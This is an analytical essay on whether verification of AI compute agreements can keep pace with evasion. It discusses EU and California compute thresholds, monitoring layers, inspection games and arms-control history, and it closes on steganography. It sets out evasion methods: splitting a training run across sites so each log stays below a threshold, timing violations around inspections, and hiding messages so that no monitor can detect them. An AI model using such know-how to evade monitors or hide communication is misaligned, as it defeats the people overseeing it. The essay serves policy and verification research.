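# Do monitoring and evasion improve at the same rate as AI advances?

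## What is monitored, what counts as evasion and how the two can be compared

Verification means checking whether the parties to a rule obey it. In AI policy, the rules mostly concern very large models: who may train them, how large a training run can be before legal duties apply, and which tests must come before release. To check compliance, a monitor has to find out who holds the computing power, what it is being used for and what research is under way. The monitor may be a regulator, a treaty body, a cloud provider, an intelligence service or a company's own security team. An evader is anyone who tries to carry out forbidden or undeclared activity without being detected.

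AI progress helps both monitoring and evasion. It improves the software that analyzes satellite images, chip signals and business records, as well as the methods that let developers train a strong model on fewer chips, or on chips in several distant buildings. A rule that inspectors can check today may be uncheckable in three years, or the reverse. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations but could after five years of serious effort.

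The answer affects which agreements are possible. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot tell whether its rivals keep to the same limits. Diplomats have begun to take up the matter. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU had backed a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the plan, and 20 other countries have signed it.

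### Compute and the laws that count it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data center chip, can do roughly 10^15 of these operations a second at the precision common in training, but a large run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At 40%, 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 290 days to reach 10^26. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

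Training builds or changes a model, and inference runs the finished one. Most chips that do inference can also train, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 digest from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to developing the most powerful AI. So if an operator says that a hall full of chips only serves customers, someone has to check that claim.

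Regulators measure compute partly because it depends on physical chips. Harack and colleagues note that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. Two such thresholds now have legal force in the EU and California.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable, and so carries "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission may designate a model that is below the threshold. These duties began in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. According to Stan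 (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, still shows enforcement of the rules already in application starting in August 2026.

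The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has become outdated. It roughly matched the compute used to train the most powerful systems when Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. By mid-2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In April 2026 it had still not committed to doing so, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

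California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law covers anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, but its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and, by default, send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

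The first official review of these definitions is due by 1 January 2027. Reviewers must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) described SB 53 as the only California law binding frontier developers as of mid-November, though a September executive order had asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

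Both the EU and the California rules begin with what the developer reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment team under Scott Singer, describes the Californian design as one that trusts companies to manage and disclose risks and gives public bodies the means to check what they disclose. That suits an identifiable company with a legal department. It does much less against an actor who reports nothing, and most verification research is about such actors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), for example, assumes a well-resourced state that is trying to cheat.

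### What there is to watch

A large training run leaves many traces. The chips pass through a narrow supply chain, which produces customs records and large payments. Data centers draw power and give off heat. The workload, or what the chips are computing, shows up in logs, traffic between chips and power use. Developers also have code and documents that an inspector could read, and staff who know what they are working on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds hiring and publications to the list.

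Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews to sort the ways of gathering such evidence into six layers. They call the layers largely independent and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What the monitor examines | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Records that AI chips keep of their own activity | Fullest view of what a chip did | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
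| Off-chip network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Off-chip analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, plus a partial re-run of the declared work | Can fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
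| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | May need no consent from the other side | Adversarial; hard for third parties to check |

Satellite images and open-source information are not among the six. Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements, because they are less robust.

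If three independent layers of monitoring each caught half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight. But whistleblower programs and interviews can both fail when the team is small and loyal, so combining them helps less than this calculation suggests. The hardware layers mostly haven't been built or stress-tested. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research and infrastructure make substantial progress.

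The six layers must establish different things depending on whether the operator has declared the activity. For declared compute, the monitor checks that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that test results are genuine. For undeclared compute, the monitor must also account for all use of known data centers and rule out hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. "Large-scale" in this work means thousands of chips for several months. At the pace given above, 5,000 H100s running for three months perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the layers start to apply at roughly the EU threshold and do not cover activity far below it.

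Scher and Thiergart would start by tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for covert data centers, because such data centers may be hard to find, many data centers can increasingly operate as one, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they were allowed in. Chips that report their own location would make these visits unnecessary, but they would need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

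### Detection, accounting and a threshold that loses its meaning

"Evasion" often refers to several different things. Daley separates them with a test case in which the United States and China agree that every training run above a set amount of compute must be declared in advance and monitored.

If one side secretly builds a cluster, the monitor faces a problem of detection. There is evidence in the heat, power use, purchases or people involved, and the monitor needs an instrument sensitive enough to pick it up.

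Now suppose every cluster is known and one operator splits a single run among them. Eight sites with 5,000 H100s each could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days if splitting the run did not slow it down. Each site would log only 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the California threshold. To identify the run, somebody has to add up the eight logs and show that they come from one run, perhaps across several firms or countries. This requires no sensors, and Daley calls it a problem of accounting and attribution. Splitting a run is also an ordinary engineering choice, and it becomes evasion only when the operator conceals that the parts belong together.

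Rising algorithmic efficiency, which means that a given capability takes less compute than before, can make a compute threshold less effective without any evasion. A developer might declare everything, stay under the threshold and still produce a model of the kind it was meant to cover, and even a perfect monitor would find no violation. Daley points to a related gap, which is that some models gain new abilities from extra computation during inference, with no new training run to declare. The remedy for both is to revise the rule. The Commission has a duty to adjust its threshold as technology changes, and California has its yearly review, but the parties to an international treaty would need to agree to each revision.

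Better satellites would not fix the problem with the eight logs, and an outdated number would still be outdated even if the logs were honest. Anyone who claims that monitors are winning or losing therefore needs to specify which problem they mean.

### What "the same rate" would mean

It also needs a measure. Four are in common use:

- The detection rate is the share of real violations that the monitor flags.
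- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted activity that the monitor wrongly flags.
- The detection floor is the smallest hidden facility or activity that a method reliably finds.
- The evasion cost is the extra money, time or lost performance that hiding imposes.

A monitor's detection rate and the number of violations it finds can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a monitor screens the records of 10,000 facilities, ten of which host violations, and has enough inspectors for 100 visits a year. Its software has a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags six violators and about 100 innocent facilities. If inspectors choose 100 of the flagged facilities at random, they find between five and six violators on average. Two years later, new software has raised the detection rate to 90% but also the false-positive rate to 3%. It flags nine violators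 and about 300 innocent facilities, so 100 visits find about three violators, half as many as before.

False alarms shaped nuclear diplomacy in a similar way. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not results from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Measured rates narrow this kind of disagreement but do not settle it.

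For comparing speeds, the detection floor is the most convenient of the four, because the evader's needs come in the same unit. Let N be the number of H100-equivalents that a forbidden run needs and D the detection floor. While N is larger than D, a run at a single site is visible. If better algorithms divide N by a factor g every year, and better instruments divide D by a factor d, then after t years:

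N/D = (N₀/D₀) × (d/g)^t

Here N₀ and D₀ are the starting values. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a run needs 20,000 H100-equivalents and the floor is 5,000. If the need falls threefold a year and the floor 1.5-fold, the two meet after two years at about 2,200, and from then on a single hidden site can carry out the run. If the need instead falls 1.5-fold a year and the floor threefold, the monitor's margin doubles every year. If both fall by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change, and whichever side is ahead stays ahead.

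The ratio also shows roughly how widely an evader must disperse to hide. At 20,000 against 5,000, an evader needs at least five sites to keep each one below the floor, and loses some speed by linking them. The ratio doesn't account for time. A regime that finds a prohibited run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning", in Daley's words, so a detection rate means little unless the delay before detection is also known.

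A monitor's measured accuracy also depends on whom it was tested against. A classifier may recognize training from power readings nearly every time when operators are not trying to fool it, but a white-box evader, who knows exactly how the classifier works, can alter the activity to avoid detection. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart thought that sorting workloads by power use alone would probably be difficult against a determined state, though temporary access to the code would help.

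### Where the disagreement lies

Several research groups hold that verification is feasible with existing or near-term means. Harack and colleagues reach this view even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that training across many sites loses almost no efficiency and that algorithms may improve fast. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centers, as well as a shared facility that both sides trust for confidential checks. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, for which they expect verification to stay limited even after five years of work. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could become confident in their checks if the open research problems are solved. Scher and Thiergart also consider verification of many agreements likely feasible, even at short notice, provided that states show substantial political will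 and let inspectors in, because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. But they say the vast majority of the mechanisms they review need years of research first.

These are careful judgments about designs, based largely on earlier literature and conversations with experts, and nobody has tried a full system against a real adversary. They also describe what would be possible by a certain date with a certain effort, so they don't give a rate of improvement or show whether evaders would have advanced further in the meantime.

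Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) take the opposite view, that verification breaks down as the compute needed for a given capability shrinks. The two sides agree on more of the facts than this suggests, since Harack and colleagues already allow for rapid algorithmic progress and accept that checks would then have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. The main disagreement is over how small the data centers subject to checks can get before there are more sites, and more intrusion at each, than states will accept. If a worrying model comes to need only a few hundred chips, it falls outside the scale for which Baker and colleagues designed their six layers.

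The answer may also differ by problem. Monitors could be gaining on hidden clusters, and keeping pace with split runs wherever operators must keep honest logs, while efficiency gains make the threshold meaningless. Daley's distinctions suggest this, although he adds that better monitoring can make states less willing to grant access. If so, an average of the two speeds would be of little use to a treaty negotiator, who needs to know which of the three problems affects a particular clause.

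## Models of how attack, defense and inspection scale

Models of conflict suggest that one side often gains when monitor and evader improve by the same factor, even though the ratio N/D stays fixed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how an attacker's prospects change when attacker and defender increase their effort in the same proportion. In the two cases they modeled in detail, ground invasions and attacks through software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

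### Why equal growth can favor attack first and defense later

Earlier scholars often expressed the balance between attack and defense as a single ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1. This assumes that the ratio stays the same as both sides spend more, so $6 million would just beat $2 million. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that an attacker can go around a wall that covers only half a border, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had double the resources.

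Their software model makes the mechanism easy to see. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Suppose a system has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides search independently. The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender, with effort D, has missed a share (N − D)/N of them. For A and D up to N, the expected number of zero-days is therefore:

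A × (N − D)/N

If there are ten flaws and each side uses two units of effort to search for them, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. The number peaks at 2.5 when each side uses five units, then falls to 1.6 at eight units and zero at ten. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly adds flaws that only the attacker knows. When both search a lot, the defender finds almost all the flaws, so few zero-days remain. The attacker also needs more effort to expect one zero-day as the defender searches more. It needs two units against a defender using five, but ten against a defender using nine.

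In the invasion model, the attacker chooses where to strike along a front, and the defender, who can't predict the choice, spreads out evenly. Suppose the front has ten points, each side can place at most one unit of troops at each point, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it meets. If both sides have two units, the attacker fills two points, meets 0.2 units at each and gets 1.2 units through. If both have five, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the attack.

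Garfinkel and Dafoe show that four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point wins there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower investment, some gaps remain that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense is their likely exception. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor that hits 80% of the time, two missiles out of ten get past, and 200 out of 1,000. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill the air with interceptors, but these would get in each other's way. Drone swarms could favor either side, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

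The software result assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders find them, the defensive phase never comes. The result also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows of it, although somebody still has to write and install the fix. But automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this overlap helps the defense. For this reason, they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

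Their model carries over fairly well to monitoring AI, which they did not write about, if we replace flaws with hiding places. The evader looks for a place that the monitor has missed. Baker and colleagues in effect aim for saturation when they ask a monitor to account for all large-scale compute. That can work if the number of hiding places is limited and the monitor can recognize a forbidden run once it looks in the right place.

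The number of hiding places may not stay limited, because a run that needs less compute fits in more buildings. Suppose the number of places doubles whenever both sides double their effort. With ten places and five units of effort per side, the formula gives the evader 2.5 places that the monitor has missed. With 20 places and ten units, it gives five, and with 40 places and 20 units, ten. The monitor keeps improving but never reaches the phase in which growth favors defense.

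### One inspection and four sites

Inspection games, which the US arms control agency began to commission in the early 1960s, model what happens when an inspector can check only a sample, as most must, and the other side knows it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the basic condition for deterring cheating. A state gets zero if it obeys, gains d if it cheats undetected, and loses b if it cheats and is caught. It does better by obeying once the probability of detection exceeds d/(b + d).

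Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evader can hide a forbidden training run at any of four sites. The evader gains 10 if the run goes undetected and loses 20 if it is caught, so the inspector needs a detection probability above one third to deter cheating. The inspector can visit one random site and, if the run is there, recognizes it 80% of the time. The detection probability is therefore 20%, and the evader cheats because the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

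If detection gets cheaper, the same budget can pay for two visits instead of one. The probability of catching the evader rises to 40%, the value of cheating drops to −2, and the evader obeys. A better instrument alone could not have achieved this, because even with perfect recognition, a single visit would have only a 25% chance of catching the evader.

The evader can respond by splitting the run between two sites. This helps only if the halves are harder to recognize than the whole. Otherwise it backfires, because a single visit now has an even chance of reaching a site with part of the run.

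| Evader's choice | Visits | Chance of recognizing what is at a site | Detection probability | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at one site | 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Whole run at one site | 2 | 80% | 40% | −2 |
| Two halves | 1 | 80% | 40% | −2 |
| Two halves | 1 | 30% | 15% | 5.5 |
| Two halves | 2 | 30% | 28.5% | 1.45 |

Splitting a run into s parts helps the evader against one visit when the chance of recognizing each part is less than 1/s of the chance of recognizing the whole. With the eight logs described earlier, the chance of recognizing each part is close to zero until someone adds the logs up. Splitting can also reduce the evader's gain. If linking the two sites reduces the value of success by a fifth, to 8, cheating against two visits is worth almost exactly zero. A modest loss from evasion can therefore matter as much as a better detector.

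Cheaper detection can also reduce evasion without more frequent checks. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where passengers decide whether to pay and the operator decides how often to check. When neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. Halving the cost of a check therefore halves fare-dodging without changing how often passengers are checked. Munich's actual rate of checks roughly fit the formula. But the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, and Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual dodgers recognized them in time.

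Similar arithmetic applies to company audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The book recommends raising the detection rate or choosing targets better rather than hiring more auditors, because automated checks cost almost nothing extra to run. However, perfect checks on eight controls would raise the 32% only to 40%, whereas checks that catch 80% of faults would raise it to 80% if they covered all 20 controls. The three-audit figure also assumes that the audits are independent, which is false if the same blind spot recurs every year.

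### Choosing when to cheat

An evader can choose the moment as well as the place. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves games in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the evader sees each visit happen. The evader can cheat safely after the last visit, so the inspector has to make the timing unpredictable. With one visit, four periods and a penalty for being caught equal to the reward for cheating, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second period and 1/3 in the third, and the inspector comes for certain in the last.

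Even against this plan, the evader can expect to gain 0.6 of the reward. A second visit cuts that to about 0.27. A single visit would have the same effect only if the penalty were seven times the reward.

Splitting the violation into two equal steps lowers the evader's expected gain from 0.6 to 0.5. If only the second step is worth anything, as when a state needs a full quantity of nuclear material for a bomb, the gain falls to 0.4. This agrees with the four-site case because von Stengel assumes that a visit always catches any violation in the same period, however small. The inspector's best plan also doesn't depend on how many violations the evader intends, so the inspector doesn't need to know whether cheating has already occurred. This is useful because inspectors usually can't tell what happened while they were away.

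Von Stengel and Avenhaus both find that inspectors do better if they can commit in advance. In von Stengel's model, if the inspector commits to a randomized schedule, the evader complies as long as visits remain. In Avenhaus's model, which covers false alarms, some cheating persists if the inspector can decide in secret whether to verify at all. If the inspector always verifies and credibly announces a high enough false-positive rate, the evader has no reason to cheat. A rate that is too low weakens deterrence because a test that almost never raises a false alarm also misses more violations.

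These results depend on the penalty, which is harder to specify for a treaty than for a ticket inspector. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each decide, at a review date, whether to pause or advance their AI programs. A government does best if it advances and its rival fails to respond. A joint pause is second best, a race is third, and waiting while the rival advances is worst. The game allows no punishment after a successful breakout, meaning an advance that goes unanswered. If timely detection only turns the breakout into a race, the penalty is the difference between a pause and a race. If an unanswered advance is worth 10, a pause 6 and a race 2, Avenhaus's condition requires detection more than half the time. If a race is worth 5, nearly as much as a pause, it requires detection more than 80% of the time. The difference between a pause and a race also limits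 what each government would pay for verification, so the governments that need the best monitoring may be the least willing to fund it.

### What inspectors learn on the side

Inspectors looking for violations also see other things, a risk that has mattered a great deal in arms control but that these games leave out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this risk. In the model, one state may arm in secret, and its rival may respond with war or its own arms build-up. The first state can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, which leaves the rival to rely on spies and satellites. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also show the rival how to win a conflict.

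Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If the minimum needed to deter cheating exceeds the maximum a state can safely reveal, no agreement is possible. The minimum rises when a state can arm quickly or when success would shift the balance of power a lot, and many governments expect both to be true of AI.

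In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states would always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. The inspected state could keep granting access until its rival was satisfied. This result depends on the assumption that enough access would make detection certain, which is plausible for missiles but less so for software, where an inspector who has the entire file can still miss a well-hidden message.

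Iraq is their most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programs but still obstructed inspections. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Britain also opposed inspections of land and air forces between the world wars, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. By contrast, spies and newspapers could follow the construction of large warships, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors.

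The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very important rivalries, but this share doesn't show how much of that spending an agreement would have prevented if the trade-off hadn't existed. Coe and Vaynman also judged the severity of the trade-off in each case themselves, though they based their judgments on what officials wrote at the time.

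Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology affect how bad the problem is. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which determines how much unrelated information an inspector could learn. They coded 24 weapons technologies and studied 29 episodes.

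| | Military use easy to tell from civilian | Military use hard to tell from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

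Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. It also thought inspections of its space systems would reveal too much.

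They expect the same outcome for AI and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Any sign of military purpose would lie deep in the code, and states would fear that even limited access could expose other systems. They suggest rules on behavior instead, although such rules allow a response only after the damage is done.

This forecast is persuasive for military AI software, but less so for a threshold on training compute, which requires a monitor to find and measure large runs whatever their purpose. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology because they are big physical installations, but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs. Vaynman and Volpe also hold monitoring technology constant in their theory, so we can't use it to determine what happens as detection improves.

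### Can a better monitor make agreement harder?

Daley starts from the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting the inspected state's secrets. He argues that AI makes both detection and spying more effective, because the software that detects a prohibited run can also extract secrets from routine compliance data. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could infer in ten years from data stored today.

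A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Better analysis removes some of that doubt but also makes it harder to estimate the most that the data could reveal. The inspected state therefore assumes the worst and shares even less, while its rival asks for more access. Domestic politics can add to the pressure, as it did during the Cold War test-ban talks. A large underground cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion, and opponents of a ban used the most generous assumptions about this method to argue that no monitoring would be adequate. Supporters pointed out how hard the method would be to carry out.

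Parts of the loop have good historical support. States have refused access because of what inspectors might learn, and politicians have used real technical doubts to demand more access. The premise about AI needs measuring, because better analysis reduces the access a monitor needs but also increases what a rival can learn from each piece of data. Daley gives plausible examples of the second effect but does not estimate which effect is larger.

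Suppose a monitor needs 100 records to reach the agreed detection rate, each record leaks one unit of sensitive information, and the inspected state will accept a leak of 120 units. With new software, the monitor needs only 50 records. If the software extracts 1.5 units from each, the leak falls to 75 units and agreement becomes easier. If it extracts three units from each, the leak rises to 150, which exceeds the state's limit, and the agreement collapses even though the monitor needs half as many records. Either could happen, and the result may differ between power readings, network traffic and chip records.

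The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached the first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I, in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the rockets mattered more, since military missiles had moved into silos while space launchers had grown larger and still used open launch pads. On either explanation, neither side had to ask for more access, so the loop in Daley's argument never started. That argument therefore applies mainly to monitoring that needs the other side's cooperation, such as logs and sensors inside data centers.

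### Revealing only whether the rule was kept

Some designs try to avoid the loop by revealing whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles contained an early example. The first round of talks had failed over an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, which the United States later decided it could not accept either. Negotiators then settled on more limited access. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides considered the arrangement good enough and much safer.

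For AI, the equivalent might be a chip that reports whether a run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model or data. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if it convinces the other side that a claim is true and reveals nothing more. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such a chip would raise the maximum amount of monitoring that a state can safely accept. It would not help a monitor whose detection is too weak.

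Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting a promise to ignore secrets. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole verification regime could resist a hostile state. Small disclosures also add up. A hundred sites that each send a weekly yes or no produce 5,200 answers a year, and the timing of those answers may reveal something even if each answer is harmless.

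Cryptography also has limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers AI outputs whose correctness depends on an outside judgment or measurement, such as a laboratory test of a proposed drug. Ideally a check would be both quick and private, but earlier research has established limits on quick checks of such computations even when privacy isn't required. Under a compute treaty, a proof about declared chips cannot rule out undeclared ones.

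A trusted third party could search for those and report only the verdict. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it, and the record in Iraq gives states reason to fear infiltration.

### What remains to be measured

Engineers could estimate several of the missing numbers now: how many more sites can host a run when its compute needs fall by half, how much harder half a run is to recognize than a whole one, and how much performance an evader loses by splitting a run. It is harder to estimate how much information a given amount of monitoring would leak to a rival, because that depends on the rival's other sources and on future software. The penalty that states would impose is a political decision, so laboratory tests can't determine it.

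Daley proposes joint trials with threat models agreed in advance, independent replication and published margins of error. Sensitive methods would stay confidential. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI moves too fast for that schedule, so he suggests short, repeated rounds of testing, which could begin as national or unofficial exercises.

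## Detecting hidden messages and machine-written text

Some limits on detection hold no matter how good the monitor's instruments become. The clearest ones come from steganography, which is hiding a message inside innocent-looking material, and steganalysis, which is trying to detect such messages. The same mathematics applies to the newer problem of distinguishing machine-written text from human-written text, and to any case where forbidden activity has to pass for permitted activity, such as when an operator disguises the signals that chips give off during a training run.

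### A missile count and two prisoners

The modern theory of hidden messages grew out of arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union needed digitally signed messages that the United States could not forge. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998), a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, recounts how such signatures turned out to be able to carry extra information that nobody could detect. The first versions carried only a couple of bits, but ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so a handful of messages might have revealed a missile's location. By 1998 the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

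The United States never used the scheme. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to high costs rather than the hidden channel.

In 1983 Simmons restated the difficulty as a story about a prison. Two inmates want to plan an escape, but the warden watches their only channel of communication. If the warden sees anything in code, both go into solitary confinement. Ordinary encryption doesn't help them, because it hides what a message means but not that there is a secret. They need messages that look harmless to the warden. The warden is the monitor, and the inmates are the evaders.

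In the signature schemes, hiding a message weakened the protection against forgery. If a message carries r bits of protection, the sender can use l of them for the hidden channel, leaving r − l. With 20 bits of protection, using ten for the channel raises a forger's chance of guessing a valid signature from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. But Simmons says in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting the channel could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

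### When no detector can beat chance

Christian Cachin turned the warden's task into a statistical test in 1998. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the definition. Let C be the probability distribution of innocent material and S the distribution of material that carries a hidden message. A scheme is ε-secure against a warden who only reads if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, stays below ε:

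KL(C, S) = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x)/S(x)) < ε

The sum is over every item x the sender might send. It is zero only if S gives every item the same probability as C does, and a scheme that achieves this is perfectly secure.

As an invented example, suppose 40% of a laboratory's innocent reports and 60% of its message-carrying reports contain a table, and the reports don't otherwise differ. The divergence is about 0.12 bits. A monitor who flags every report with a table has a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%. This works poorly for a single report, but if the monitor has 50 reports that are either all innocent or all carrying messages, counting the tables correctly identifies which kind they are about 92% of the time.

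If the evader fixes the flaw, so that 40% of the message-carrying reports also contain a table, the detection rate and the false-positive rate are both 40%, and they stay equal however many reports the monitor reads. No other detector can do better, however capable it is, because there is nothing left in the reports to find. This result covers only what the monitor reads, though. The evader's colleagues may still talk, and an inspector may still search the evader's computer.

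*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* includes a theorem that a scheme for hiding messages is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between the hidden messages and the innocent material. A coupling pairs two random quantities without changing the distribution of either. A second theorem identifies the couplings that carry the most information, so the evader can have perfect security and the highest possible capacity at once.

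For a long time, this result seemed to apply only to hypothetical evaders. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) called it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure scheme for complex material such as digital media, because neither side knows exactly how such material is distributed. For example, nobody can state the probability of every photograph a camera might take.

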